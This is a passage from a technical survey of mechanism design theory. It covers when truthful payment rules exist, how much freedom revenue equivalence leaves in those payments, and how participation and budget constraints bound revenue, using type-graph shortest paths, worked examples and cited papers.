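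In the plane, the construction places this rule around a triangular hole. It extends each side of the triangle in one direction, like the blades of a pinwheel, so that the three lines divide the rest of the plane into three regions, and assigns a different lottery to each region. Any three types, one on each extended side, form a negative cycle. Such a triangle, with a type on each extension, exists for every planar set whose closure is not convex. In three or more dimensions a loop can avoid a hole, so the construction uses a prism and the fact that types with the same outcome must pay the same.

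When the probabilities must add up to 1, the same test applies after subtracting each type's average value over the outcomes from its value for each outcome. This doesn't change the agent's preferences, because the agent is certain to get one of them.

The theorem guarantees only that some lottery rule fails, so it leaves room for exceptions. Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy (2021), in *When is a monotone function cyclically monotone?*, study buyers with *gross substitutes* preferences, for whom a rise in the price of some goods never reduces demand for the others. This type set is not convex. For example, suppose one buyer wants good 3 and one of goods 1 and 2, while another wants good 1 and one of goods 2 and 3, and each wanted good is worth 1. Both have gross substitutes preferences, but their average does not. At prices of 0.70, 0.45 and 0.70, the average buyer takes goods 1 and 3. If the price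 of good 1 rises to 0.80, this buyer switches to good 2 alone, giving up good 3 although its price has not changed.

Even so, Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy prove that every deterministic rule on this type set that passes the pairwise checks has supporting payments. Their general theorem, for finitely many outcomes, has three conditions:

- Any closed loop in the type set can shrink to a point without leaving the set.
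- The region of types associated with each outcome is in one piece.
- If the regions of two outcomes do not touch, the arc between the outcomes is at least as long as some chain of arcs through regions that do.

The last condition replaces the ordering of types used when types lie on a line. For gross substitutes, they show that the type set contains the straight line from any type to any additive type, which values a bundle at the sum of its items' values. Every nonempty region contains an additive type, so the theorem applies.

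On other type sets, checking triples is enough even though checking pairs is not. *Implementation in multidimensional dichotomous domains* (Mishra and Roy, 2013) proves that checking cycles of three types is sufficient when each agent values every acceptable outcome equally and all other outcomes at zero, provided the type set is rich enough. To see why checking pairs can fail, suppose three types each value any outcome they accept at 5. The first accepts a and c and gets a, the second accepts only a and gets b, and the third accepts b and c and gets c. No swap between two types would raise the total value, but if the first took c, the second a and the third b, the total would rise from 10 to 15.

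### Infinitely many outcomes

If a rule can use infinitely many different lotteries, pairwise checks may not be enough, even on a convex type set. Suppose the types are all weighted averages of x, y and z, and each type gets a lottery over a, b and c whose probabilities equal its weights on x, y and z. If the weights of two types differ by d₁, d₂ and d₃, their pairwise check passes with ½(d₁² + d₂² + d₃²) to spare. But x, y and z still get a, b and c for certain, so their cycle has length −3.

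The supplement by Bikhchandani and colleagues has an example with two identical units. A buyer values the first unit at v₁ and the second at v₂, each between 0 and 1. The buyer gets at least one unit with probability (v₁ + 2v₂)/3 and both with probability v₂/3. Every pairwise check passes, but the clockwise cycle through the corners and side midpoints of the square of types has length −⅓.

Archer and Kleinberg identify the additional condition a rule must satisfy, which they call vortex-freeness. Suppose an agent's type moves along a path in small steps, and each step contributes the amount by which the new type values the previous type's outcome more than the previous type does. As the steps shrink, the sum of these amounts becomes an integral. If truthful payments exist, this integral is the change in an honest agent's utility along the path, so it must be zero for any path that returns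 to its start. A rule is *vortex-free* if, for every type and every plane through it, the integral is zero around all sufficiently small triangles with a corner at that type.

Their theorem applies to any convex type set, with finitely or infinitely many outcomes, and assumes that these integrals exist. Payments support a rule exactly when the rule is vortex-free and each type passes the pairwise check with all types sufficiently close to it. The lottery rule above fails the vortex test everywhere. The integral around the triangle from x to y to z and back is 4.5, and a triangle with sides one-tenth as long still has a nonzero integral, 0.045.

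Both conditions concern only nearby types in a single plane. On a convex type set, suitable payments therefore exist for the whole set if each type has a neighbourhood on which some payments work. They also exist if some payments work on each two-dimensional slice of the set, however many dimensions it has. Carroll (2011), in *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?*, finds that ruling out lies to nearby types also rules out all other lies on convex sets of ordinal preferences, which only rank the outcomes.

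Archer and Kleinberg also apply their theorem to rules that divide the possible reports into cases and use a different formula for each, as computer programs often do. Suppose the type set is convex, each formula is truthful on its own region, and the regions satisfy some technical conditions on their shape. To confirm that the whole rule is truthful, the designer then needs to check only pairs of nearby types on either side of a boundary. If the type set is not convex, local checks like these can be insufficient, even when the set is two-dimensional and has no holes.

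## How much freedom the payments leave, 2007 to 2026

The no-negative-cycle test shows whether truthful payments exist, but when they do, there are usually many. In the 10-and-4 example, the seller may charge type H anything from 2 to 5 more than type L. Under some other allocation rules, the seller can only raise or lower every type's payment by the same amount. Path lengths in the type graph give the exact range in each case.

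### The range for a pair of types

Fix one agent and the others' reports, and suppose that the type graph has no negative cycle. Let dist(s, t) be the length of the shortest path from s to t, or the greatest lower bound of the path lengths if there are infinitely many types. Take any truthful payments p and any path from s to t. On each arc of the path, honesty limits the rise in the payment to the length of the arc. Adding these limits along the path shows that p(t) − p(s) is at most the length of the path. This holds for every path, so p(t) − p(s) ≤ dist(s, t). Exchanging the two types gives p(s) − p(t) ≤ dist(t, s), and therefore

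−dist(t, s) ≤ p(t) − p(s) ≤ dist(s, t).

The difference p(t) − p(s) can reach both ends of this range. Under Rochet's shortest-path payments from s, s pays nothing and t pays dist(s, t), so the difference is dist(s, t). Under the shortest-path payments from t, t pays nothing and s pays dist(t, s), so the difference is −dist(t, s). The honesty constraints are linear, so any weighted average of these two payment rules is also truthful, and the difference can take every value in between. The width of the range is dist(s, t) + dist(t, s), the length of the shortest round trip from s to t and back.

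The upper end also follows from linear-programming duality. The primal problem maximizes p(t) − p(s) subject to the honesty constraints. The dual problem minimizes the total length of a flow, which puts non-negative weights on the arcs so that one unit leaves s, one unit arrives at t, and the flow balances at every other type. Such a flow splits into paths from s to t and cycles, and the cycles cannot reduce the total length, so sending the whole unit along a shortest path is optimal.

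For the 10-and-4 buyer, dist(L, H) = 5 and dist(H, L) = −2. The round trip has length 3, which is the width of the range from 2 to 5. The sign of this length also determines whether payments exist, so with two types, the margin by which a rule passes the feasibility test equals the freedom it leaves in the payments.

### When only a constant is free

An allocation rule satisfies *revenue equivalence* if any two truthful payment rules for it differ, for each agent, only by an amount that does not depend on the agent's own report. Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues (2009), in *Characterization of Revenue Equivalence*, proved that this happens exactly when

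dist(s, t) + dist(t, s) = 0 for every pair of types s and t,

for each agent and each list of the others' reports. The result follows from the range above, because the payment difference has a single possible value exactly when the range has zero width. It is enough to check round trips from one reference type, since a round trip between any two other types can go through it.

The theorem allows any number of types and outcomes. Heydenreich and colleagues illustrate it with three types and three outcomes, valued as follows.

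| | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | a |
| Type 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | b |
| Type 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | c |

Suppose the price of a is 0. Type 1 must not prefer c, so c costs at least 1, and type 3 must not prefer a, so c costs at most 1. The price of c is therefore 1. Comparing types 1 and 2 shows that b costs between 2 and 3. Comparing types 2 and 3 shows that b costs between 2 and 3 more than c, so between 3 and 4. The price of b must therefore be 3.

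In the type graph, the arcs from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 have lengths 3, −2 and −1, which add up to zero. The direct round trip between types 1 and 2 has length 1, but returning through type 3 reduces it to zero. Every constraint on a cycle of length zero holds with equality under all truthful payments, because the payment changes around a cycle must add up to zero and any slack would make their sum negative.

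When there are finitely many types, a small change in one valuation can destroy this kind of uniqueness. If type 1 valued a at 2.1, the cycle would have length 0.1 and the prices could vary somewhat. If type 1 valued a at 1.9, the cycle would have negative length and no prices would make the mechanism truthful.

Uniqueness depends on the allocation rule as well as the types. Heydenreich and colleagues keep the same three types but give c to type 1 and b to types 2 and 3. For truthful reporting, b must now cost at least 1 more than c because of type 1 and at most 2 more because of type 3, so any difference from 1 to 2 works.

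With finitely many types, we can also count the directions in which payments can move. Two types belong to the same group if their round trip has length zero. Payments within a group can only rise or fall together, so after setting one payment to zero, the number of free directions is the number of groups minus one. The three-type example has one group and the 10-and-4 buyer has two. *Tropical Geometry and Mechanism Design* (2016) describes revenue equivalence geometrically as the case where the set of feasible payments, with constants removed, has dimension zero.

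### Why different auctions raise the same revenue

The name "revenue equivalence" comes from auction theory. Suppose two bidders have independent values, each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the item goes to the bidder with the higher value. A bidder with value θ wins with probability θ. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the other bid, which averages θ/2 when θ wins, so the bidder's average payment is θ²/2. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, which is θ/2 in equilibrium, so the average payment is again θ²/2. Either auction brings the seller ⅓ on average.

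The agreement follows from the graph. Requiring truthfulness on average gives the same kind of constraints as before, with arc lengths calculated from winning probabilities. Both auctions give a bidder with value θ the same chance of winning, so they have the same arc lengths, and passing through many intermediate values makes a round trip between two values as short as desired. Their average payments can therefore differ only by a constant, which is zero because a bidder with value 0 pays nothing in either auction. Heydenreich and colleagues extend their theorem to this setting when types are independent. If types are correlated, the average payment after a given report also depends on the true type, and side bets can change average payments without changing the allocation.

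### Conditions on the set of types

Earlier results gave sufficient conditions for uniqueness. The first concerned efficient rules, which choose the outcome with the highest total value. Such a rule becomes truthful if each agent receives the others' total reported value for the chosen outcome, minus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. Economists call these transfers *Groves payments*. They make each agent's utility equal to the total value minus something the agent cannot influence. In 1977 Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that an efficient rule has no other truthful payments if every continuous way of valuing the outcomes is a possible type. In 1979 Bengt Holmström showed that it is enough for a smooth path of types to connect any two types, with values changing at a bounded rate along the path.

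In his 1981 paper on auctions, Myerson showed that when types fill an interval, payments are unique up to a constant for every truthful rule, not only efficient ones. Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal (2002) generalized the argument to any set of outcomes, assuming that values are differentiable in the type and satisfy some regularity conditions. When the type changes slightly, an honest agent's utility changes at the same rate as the value of the assigned outcome, because the agent was already reporting optimally. The allocation rule fixes this rate at every type, so the utilities under any two truthful payment rules differ only by a constant.

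With finitely many outcomes, values need not be differentiable. It is enough that they are continuous and that the type set is connected, meaning it does not split into two separate pieces. Heydenreich and colleagues prove this with the outcome graph, where the length of the arc from α to β is the smallest margin by which any type that gets β values it above α.

1. Divide the outcomes into any two non-empty groups. The types that get an outcome in the first group and the types that get one in the second together make up the type set. Since it is connected, some type t is a limit of types from both sides.
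2. There are finitely many outcomes, so some outcome α in the first group and some β in the second each occur at types arbitrarily close to t.
3. A type near t that gets β prefers it to α by about v(β, t) − v(α, t), and a type near t that gets α prefers it to β by about the opposite amount. The round trip between α and β can therefore be no longer than zero, and it cannot be negative.
4. This holds for every division of the outcomes, so a chain of zero-length round trips links any two outcomes. The payment for one outcome then fixes all the others.

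This is why the price had to be exactly 6 when any value from 0 to 10 was possible and the unit went to buyers with values of 6 or more.

*A non-differentiable approach to revenue equivalence* (Chung and Olszewski, 2007) shows which type sets make the payments of every truthful rule unique up to a constant when there are finitely many outcomes. Uniqueness fails exactly when the designer can price the outcomes and divide them into two groups so that each type prefers its favourite in one group to everything in the other by more than some fixed margin ε, with some types on each side. The designer can then raise every price in one group by ε without changing anyone's choice, so the rule that gives each type its favourite outcome has two payment rules that do not differ by a constant. *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (2026) uses this theorem to determine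 the payments of an efficient mechanism.

The condition is slightly weaker than connectedness. In one of Chung and Olszewski's examples, a principal assigns an agent to one of two tasks. The first costs the agent an amount c between 0 and 1, and the second costs d·c, where d is 0, 1 or 2 depending on the agent's ability. The possible cost pairs form three separate line segments. But only the difference between the two costs affects the agent's choice, and it can be any number between −1 and 1, so payments are unique. If the second task costs 2d + d·c instead, the difference is between −1 and 0 when d = 0 and at least 2 otherwise. A principal who gives the second task to agents with d = 0 and the first to everyone else can then pay anything from 0 to 2 more for the second task than for the first.

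For rules that use lotteries over finitely many outcomes, Chung and Olszewski need a stronger condition than connectedness. It must be possible to get from any type to any other in arbitrarily small steps whose total length stays below a fixed bound. They left open whether connectedness alone would be enough, and the following example shows that it is not. Let a type be a list of values between 0 and ⅓ for three goods, and give each type each good with a probability equal to its value for that good. The total slack in the truthfulness constraints around any closed route through the types is then half the sum of the squared steps. Some curves in three-dimensional space, related to the Koch snowflake, are so crinkled that the squared distance between any two points is at least k times the fraction of the curve between them, for some fixed k > 0. If the types form such a curve, the total slack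 on a round trip between its ends is at least k, however small the steps are, so the payments are not unique.

### The largest and smallest payments

If a rule does leave some freedom, the designer needs to know the limits of the whole payment schedule, not only of one pair. Kos and Messner (2008), in *Extremal Incentive Compatible Transfers*, describe them for any set of types. Choose a reference type r that pays zero, and consider all finite chains of types t₀, t₁, …, t_k that start at r and end at t. The largest and smallest truthful payments for t are

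largest: inf Σᵢ [v(f(tᵢ), tᵢ) − v(f(tᵢ₋₁), tᵢ)],

smallest: sup Σᵢ [v(f(tᵢ), tᵢ₋₁) − v(f(tᵢ₋₁), tᵢ₋₁)].

Each term in the first sum is the outcome value that a type on the chain loses by reporting the previous type, and each term in the second is the outcome value that a type gains by reporting the next one. The formulas equal dist(r, t) and −dist(t, r), so they give the ends of the range found above. Kos and Messner also prove that each formula, applied to all types at once, gives a truthful payment rule. For the largest payments, this is Rochet's construction. For the smallest, one way to get from s to r is through t, so dist(s, r) ≤ ℓ(s, t) + dist(t, r). Rearranging gives the honesty constraint for type t against reporting s.

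A rule has truthful payments exactly when the smallest payment never exceeds the largest, and it satisfies revenue equivalence exactly when the two are equal for every type. Frongillo and Kash give the same test for uniqueness in terms of an honest agent's utility. Once the utility is fixed at one type, its upper and lower bounds must be equal.

Kos and Messner warn that payments between the two extremes need not be truthful. Take the 10-and-4 buyer with the third type M, who values the unit at 7 and gets it with probability ¾, and let L be the reference type.

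| Payment schedule | L pays | M pays | H pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0 | 1.75 | 4.25 | truthful |
| Smallest | 0 | 1 | 2.75 | truthful |
| Halfway between them | 0 | 1.375 | 3.5 | truthful |
| M's smallest, H's largest | 0 | 1 | 4.25 | H reports M |
| M's largest, H's smallest | 0 | 1.75 | 2.75 | M reports H |

In the fourth row, type H gets 10 − 4.25 = 5.75 from reporting honestly and 7.5 − 1 = 6.5 from reporting M. Each payment is within its own limits, but the two differ by 3.25, and H will pay at most 2.5 more to get a whole unit instead of ¾. A weighted average of truthful schedules stays truthful because it applies the same weights to every payment.

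The largest payments depend on the reference type. If H pays zero, the largest payments for L and M are −2.75 and −1.75. Adding 2.75 to all three payments gives 0, 1 and 2.75 for L, M and H, which are the smallest payments when L is the reference. Kos and Messner use these schedules for problems with voluntary participation and a balanced budget.

When types lie on a line with a gap, truthfulness leaves some freedom in the payments. Suppose a buyer's value θ can be any number from 0 to 1 except those strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, type θ gets the unit with probability θ, and type 0 pays nothing. Without the gap, the payment must be θ²/2. With the gap, this remains true up to 0.4. The probability then rises by 0.2 between types 0.4 and 0.6, and the designer can price this increase at any rate from 0.4 to 0.6, which adds between 0.08 and 0.12 to the payment. Above the gap, payments are therefore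 θ²/2 plus a constant between −0.02 and 0.02. The width of this range, 0.04, is the width of the gap times the rise in probability across it.

### Kinks and jumps

Payments can retain some freedom even when types form an interval, if there are infinitely many outcomes. In *Mechanism Design Without Revenue Equivalence*, Carbajal and Ely (2012) consider an agent of type θ between 0 and 1 who gains θ from each unit up to a quantity of θ and loses θ from each unit beyond it. The efficient rule gives type θ a quantity of θ. Charging nothing is truthful, since every type gets its ideal quantity, but so is charging θ²/2.

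These are the smallest and largest payment rules in which type 0 pays nothing. For s below t, the arc from s to t has length t(t − s), as it does for a buyer who gets the unit with probability θ, so dist(0, θ) is again θ²/2. The arc back has length s(t − s), so the arc straight from θ to 0 has length zero. No path has negative length, so dist(θ, 0) is zero and the round-trip distance is θ²/2. For an ordinary buyer, who values every extra unit at θ, the arc back would have length −s(t − s), and the path lengths in the two directions would cancel as the steps shrank. Here the lower type also loses by claiming to be the higher one, because it would receive more than it wants. Carbajal and Ely point out that such kinks arise naturally when people are averse to losses relative to a reference point, and that an efficient or profitable rule may put many types at their kinks.

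Discontinuities are another source of freedom. Suppose the value of an outcome is a number w that depends on the type multiplied by a quantity q that depends on the outcome, and w and q move together across types. A direct round trip between types s and t then costs

(w(t) − w(s)) (q(t) − q(s)),

and a round trip through a chain of types costs the sum of these products over its steps. Payments are unique exactly when this sum can be made as small as desired for every pair of types.

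On an interval, this means that w and q have no common jump. If both jump at the same place, every chain has a step across both jumps, and that step adds at least the product of the jump sizes to the sum. If they have no common jump, then for any ε > 0, at least one of them changes by less than ε close enough to each side of every point. The interval can therefore be divided into finitely many steps, on each of which w or q rises by less than ε. The sum is then at most ε times the total rise in w and q together, which goes to zero with ε.

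For example, suppose types range from 0 to 1. Types below ½ value a good at 0 and do not get it, while types from ½ upwards value it at 1 and get it. Any price from 0 to 1 keeps the mechanism truthful, because the low types would gain nothing by buying, the high types lose nothing by buying, and no type has an intermediate value that would narrow the range.

The price can vary only if value and quantity jump across the same gap between types. If type ½ and all higher types value the good at 1, but only the higher types get it, the price must be exactly 1, because type ½ would buy at a lower price and the higher types would not buy at a higher one. A chain of types can then pass through ½, between the jump in value and the jump in quantity, so the product of the two changes is zero at each step.

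### Replacing an interval by a grid

Computations usually replace an interval of types with finitely many points, so the allocation changes in jumps. Suppose a buyer's value θ can be anything between 0 and 1, and the buyer gets the unit with probability θ. On the full interval, type 1 must pay exactly ½ more than type 0. On a grid with n equal steps, the payment difference between neighbouring types can vary within a range of width 1/n², and these ranges add up to 1/n. Type 1 can then pay between ½ − 1/(2n) and ½ + 1/(2n) more than type 0, which is 0.45 to 0.55 with ten steps and 0.495 to 0.505 with a hundred. A program that maximizes payments on the grid therefore slightly overstates what the designer can charge when all types are possible.

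This extra freedom disappears as the grid becomes finer, but the freedom created by a common jump remains. In the example with jumps at ½, the price can be anything from 0 to 1 on every grid that has types on both sides of the jump. One grid is not enough to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. Suppose value and quantity both rise linearly from 0 to 1 as the type goes from 0.500 to 0.501. On the full interval, the price of the good must be ½. A grid with steps of 0.01 has no type on the slope, so the price range is 0 to 1. If the grid divides the slope into k equal steps, the range has width 1/k. A designer who finds a wide range on one grid has to refine the grid to find out whether the range narrows.

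With several goods, a bound comes from optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution of mass onto another at the lowest cost. Solutions to the dual of the transport problem are called *Kantorovich potentials*. If values are linear in the type, the utility functions of honest agents are Kantorovich potentials for a cost equal to minus the dot product of type and outcome, so a bound on how much the potentials can differ also bounds how much the payments can differ. *Quantitative Uniqueness of Kantorovich Potentials* (Ford 2026) treats the equivalent problem with squared distance as the cost and shows that if the types form a grid with step ε that fills a box, any two potentials differ, apart from a constant, by at most a multiple of ε. The multiple depends only on the number of dimensions and how far apart the outcomes can be.

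Randomly sampled types give a weaker guarantee. For N types drawn from a well-behaved distribution over a d-dimensional region, Ford's bound on the expected freedom falls in proportion to (log N / N) to the power 1/(2d). With three goods, the exponent is 1/6, so the bound shrinks slowly as the sample grows.

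## Participation, minimum payments and the largest revenue

The type graph so far contains only the honesty constraints, which limit the differences between payments. Participation constraints limit each payment separately. *Single and Multi-Dimensional Optimal Auctions* (Malakhov and Vohra, 2004) adds them to the graph by treating staying out as one more report, with a payment of zero.

### A node for staying out

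Fix one agent and the others' reports, and suppose that there are finitely many types and no negative cycle. Let u₀(t) be what type t gets by staying out, its *outside option*, which has been zero until now. Add a node ∅ for staying out, set p(∅) = 0, and draw an arc from ∅ to each type t of length

v(f(t), t) − u₀(t).

This arc represents the constraint that type t does not lose by taking part. No arc leads into ∅, so the new node adds no cycles.

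Let D(t) be the shortest distance from ∅ to t. If the designer charges D(t), every type participates, because D(t) is at most the length of the direct arc from ∅ to t. Every type also reports truthfully, for the same reason as under Rochet's shortest-path payments. No other truthful, voluntary payments charge any type more, because the constraints along any path from ∅ to t together imply that p(t) is at most the length of that path.

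For the 10-and-4 buyer, the arcs from ∅ have length 10 to H and 2 to L. The route to H through L has length 2 + 5 = 7, which is shorter than the direct arc. Going to L through H is longer than going directly, at 10 − 2 = 8. The largest payments are therefore 7 for H and 2 for L.

One schedule can have the largest feasible payment for every type at once because each constraint caps one type's payment at either a constant or another type's payment plus a constant. If two schedules satisfy all the constraints, so does the schedule that charges each type the larger of its two payments.

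Adding a possible type adds paths to the graph, which can shorten distances but not lengthen them. Ruling out types can therefore let the designer charge more. For example, if the buyer may also be type M, who values the unit at 7 and gets it with probability ¾, the most that H can pay falls from 7 to 6.25.

Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025), in *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces*, apply this to auctions that must give the goods to whoever values them most. In their example, bidder 2 offers 3 for item B and bidder 3 offers 1 for item A. The seller knows that bidder 1 wants exactly one of the two items and values it at 4 or more, but not which one. Bidder 1 bids 5 for A and wins it. Three ways of charging bidder 1 give different amounts:

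| Payment rule | Calculation | Bidder 1 pays |
|---|---|---|
| What bidder 1's presence costs the others | 4 − 3 | 1 |
| The same, measured against bidder 1's weakest possible type | 5 − 3 | 2 |
| Shortest distance from ∅ | arc of length 4 to either item | 4 |

The first rule is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, the standard efficient auction. The second is the best possible when the type set is connected, because truthful payments are then unique up to a constant. Here the type set has two separate pieces, so the designer can set a different constant for each. If bidder 1 might also value A at 4 and B at 5, an efficient rule would still assign A to that type, and the price of A could then be at most 3 when the price of B is 4. Prasad and colleagues prove that the distances give the unique revenue-maximising payments for an efficient rule, but leave open how to compute the arc lengths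 in large auctions.

### Minimum payments

Suppose now that type t must pay at least m(t). The designer may refuse to pay subsidies, so that m(t) = 0, or may have a cost to recover. The constraint p(t) ≥ m(t) becomes an arc from t back to ∅ of length −m(t). Such arcs create new cycles, which leave ∅, travel to some type t and return. The shortest of them through t has length D(t) − m(t), so suitable payments exist exactly when

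D(t) ≥ m(t) for every type t.

If the test succeeds, the payments D(t) satisfy all the constraints, so minimum payments never lower the most the designer can collect. They only affect whether the rule is feasible.

For the buyer, the test fails as soon as L must pay more than 2 or H more than 7. The certificates differ:

| Minimum | Constraints that the certificate adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L pays at least 3 | t_L ≤ 2 and −t_L ≤ −3 | 0 ≤ −1 |
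| H pays at least 8 | t_L ≤ 2, t_H − t_L ≤ 5 and −t_H ≤ −8 | 0 ≤ −1 |

The first is a direct conflict between what L must pay and what L is willing to pay. The second involves L's participation, even though the minimum applies only to H. The seller could in principle collect 10 from H, but H can claim to be L, and L will pay at most 2.

If each payment must cover the expected cost of delivery, and a unit costs c, the minimum payments are c for H and c/2 for L. The test requires c ≤ 7 and c/2 ≤ 2. The second condition is stricter, so the rule is feasible only when c ≤ 4. If the seller only rules out subsidies, both minimums are 0 and the test is satisfied. The unbounded strip of feasible payments then shrinks to a parallelogram with corners (2, 0), (5, 0), (7, 2) and (4, 2).

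Malakhov and Vohra's version of the node rules out subsidies. Their extra type values every outcome at zero and, like any other type, must not gain by a false report, which requires p(t) ≥ 0 for every t. This makes no difference when people are buying something they want, but it would wrongly reject the rule that made the buyer carry out a duty costing 20, because that rule works only with subsidies.

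With infinitely many types, D(t) is the greatest lower bound of the path lengths and may be minus infinity, in which case no payments secure participation. The test with minimum payments also covers this case, since minus infinity is below any minimum payment.

### An agent's own budget

A limit on what an agent can pay shortens the arcs from ∅. If everyone knows that the buyer has only 3 to spend, the arc to H has length 3 instead of 10. H then pays 3, and L pays 1 instead of 2, because L would claim to be H if the payments differed by less than 2. With a budget of 1, H pays at most 1 and L must receive at least 1, so the rule becomes infeasible if the seller refuses to pay subsidies.

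*Monotonicity, Revenue Equivalence and Budgets* (Mu'alem, 2014) studies agents whose values and budgets are both private. The no-negative-cycle test remains exact if agents cannot overstate their budgets. The arc lengths then exclude any gain from claiming an outcome that the rule gives only to agents with larger budgets.

Mu'alem's example shows why it matters whether agents can overstate their budgets. An agent has a budget of 10 or 20 and values outcomes *a* and *b* either at 20 and 10 or at 11 and 0. The rule gives *a* to anyone who reports a budget of 20 and *b* to anyone who reports 10. The price of *b* must be zero, because some agents who get *b* value it at zero. The price of *a* can then be at most 10, or an agent with a budget of 20 who values *a* at 20 and *b* at 10 would report 10 to get *b*. Charging 10 for *a* and nothing for *b* works if agents cannot overstate their budgets.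 If they can, an agent with a budget of 10 and values of 11 and 0 reports 20 and buys *a*.

When there are at least two agents and any list of non-negative values is possible, Mu'alem shows that a single finite budget, even a publicly known one, rules out truthful payments for every rule that maximises total value or a weighted version of it. Under such a rule, an agent must pay for the value that others lose, which has no upper limit.

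### Outside options and critical types

In the buyer example, the arc to L comes first on the shortest paths to both types. Kos and Messner call a type *critical* when it gains least from taking part. They look for a type r that is critical under the largest extremal payments with r as the reference type. If such a type exists, raising those payments until r is indifferent about taking part gives the largest truthful, voluntary payments.

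Finding r is a circular problem, because the payments depend on the reference type and the critical type depends on the payments. Kos and Messner give a condition that breaks the circle. If some type gains least relative to its outside option from every outcome, that type is critical whatever the rule. L satisfies the condition when both outside options are zero. When H has something better to do elsewhere, matters change:

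| H's outside option | H pays at most | L pays at most | Indifferent about taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | L |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | both |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | H |

In the last row, the seller must set H's payment low enough for H to participate, which also lowers L's payment. In the middle row, no type is critical. With L as the reference, the extremal payments are 0 for L and 5 for H, and H gains less than L. With H as the reference, they are −2 for L and 0 for H, and L gains less than H, so the search alternates between the two types. The distances from ∅ still give the largest payments, because the direct arc from ∅ to each type is a shortest path.

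Partners who own shares of a firm are the classic case in which the critical type lies somewhere in the middle. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) considers partners with independent private values for the whole firm, which should go to whoever values it most. A partner who refuses to take part keeps their share. Partners with low values expect to sell, and those with high values expect to buy. The critical type, which gains least from taking part, expects to end up with exactly the share it already owns. It therefore has no reason to overstate or understate its value, and needs no compensation for reporting it truthfully.

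Suppose there are two partners, each with a value θ equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Type θ wins the asset with probability θ, so the critical type of a partner with share ρ is θ = ρ. The arc from ∅ to that type has length ρ·ρ − ρ·ρ = 0. Continuing from there in ever smaller steps gives the largest average payment,

(θ² − ρ²)/2,

which leaves a net gain of (θ − ρ)²/2. With a half share, a partner who values the firm at 1 pays 0.375 on average, and one who values it at nothing receives 0.125. Averaged over all types, the partner pays 1/6 − ρ²/2, which is 1/24 for a half share and −⅓ for a sole owner. Large owners are expensive to bring to the table. In general, with n partners and values drawn from a distribution F, the critical type solves F(θ)ⁿ⁻¹ = ρ.

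### Shipping probability at least cost

Suppose type t has probability π(t) and the designer wants to maximize the average payment, Σ π(t) p(t), for a fixed allocation rule. Since D(t) is the largest feasible payment for each type, setting p(t) = D(t) is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

The dual problem gives a different view of the same number. Put a weight λ ≥ 0 on each arc. The weighted constraints add up to a bound on the average payment when, at every type,

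weight coming in − weight going out = π(t).

One unit of probability therefore leaves ∅, and each type absorbs its own share. The dual problem is to route this probability so that the sum over arcs of probability times length is as small as possible. Arcs have no capacity limits, so an optimal plan sends each type's share along a shortest path from ∅.

Let H have probability ⅓ and L probability ⅔. The whole unit travels from ∅ to L at a cost of 2. Then ⅔ stays at L and the remaining ⅓ goes on to H at 5 per unit, which costs 5/3. The total is 2 + 5/3 = 11/3, which equals the expected revenue when H pays 7 and L pays 2. The shipping plan also proves that no higher revenue is possible, because the amounts shipped, 1 and ⅓, serve as weights on the constraints. Adding L's participation constraint to one-third of H's honesty constraint gives ⅔t_L + ⅓t_H ≤ 11/3.

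The same method works when honesty need only be best on average over the other agents' values. In Malakhov and Vohra's example, two agents each value a good at 1 or 2 with equal probability. The higher value wins and a coin toss settles ties, so an agent wins with probability ¼ after reporting 1 and ¾ after reporting 2. The distances are ¼ for value 1 and ¼ + 2(¾ − ¼) = 5/4 for value 2, so each agent pays ¾ on average.

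### Letting the allocation vary

Now let the seller choose the probabilities as well, h for H and q for L, with q at most h so that the rule is feasible. L pays 4q and H pays 4q + 10(h − q). The average payment is

⅔ · 4q + ⅓ · (10h − 6q) = ⅓ · 10h + ⅔ · 1q.

The seller earns as much as if H paid 10 per unit and L paid 1 per unit, with no incentive problem. These numbers are the types' *virtual values*. L's is 4 − 3 = 1, where 3 is the revenue the seller loses from H for each unit sold to L, because each extra unit for L lets H keep 6 more and H is half as common as L. Since L's virtual value is positive, revenue is largest at q = 1, where the seller sells to both types at 4 and earns 4. Setting q = ½ earns 11/3, and selling only to H at 10 earns 10/3.

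If H's probability were above 0.4, L's virtual value would be negative and the seller would earn more by selling only to H. Revenue is linear in q in either case, so q = 1/2 never earns strictly more than both q = 1 and q = 0.

Any shipping plan λ gives such a formula. Regrouping its weighted constraints by outcome, with outside options at zero, shows that revenue is at most Σ π(t) ψ(f(t), t), where

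ψ(x, t) = v(x, t) − (1/π(t)) Σₛ λ(t, s) [v(x, s) − v(x, t)].

The sum is the gain to the types s that are tempted to imitate t when t gets outcome x. A poor shipping plan still gives a valid bound, but the bound is loose. If the probability goes straight from ∅ to each type, the virtual values equal the true values and the bound is 6, the buyer's full value for the unit.

For values θ₁ < θ₂ < … on a line, the best plan for any non-decreasing rule runs from ∅ to θ₁ and up through each neighbour in turn, which gives

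ψₖ = θₖ − (θₖ₊₁ − θₖ) · Pr(value above θₖ) / πₖ.

The top type's virtual value is its true value. On an interval, the formula for the virtual value becomes θ − (1 − F(θ))/g(θ), where g is the density of F, as Myerson found in 1981. If the value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, this is 2θ − 1, and the revenue-maximizing price for a single buyer is ½. A grid of n equally likely values k/n gives 2k/n − 1, which is the same formula with θ = k/n.

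With several bidders, the seller gives the unit to the bidder with the highest virtual value, as long as it is not negative. Suppose there are two bidders like the 10-and-4 buyer, and a coin toss settles ties. Against a rival of type L, a bidder gets the unit for certain if its type is H and with probability ½ if its type is L. This is the same allocation rule as before, so the payments are again 7 and 2. Against a rival of type H, a bidder pays 5 on average if its type is H and nothing if its type is L. The seller collects 6 on average, which equals the expected value of the higher of the two virtual values.

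Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2024), in *Discrete Single-Parameter Optimal Auction Design*, derive all this through a chain of linear programs, without guessing the virtual values in advance.

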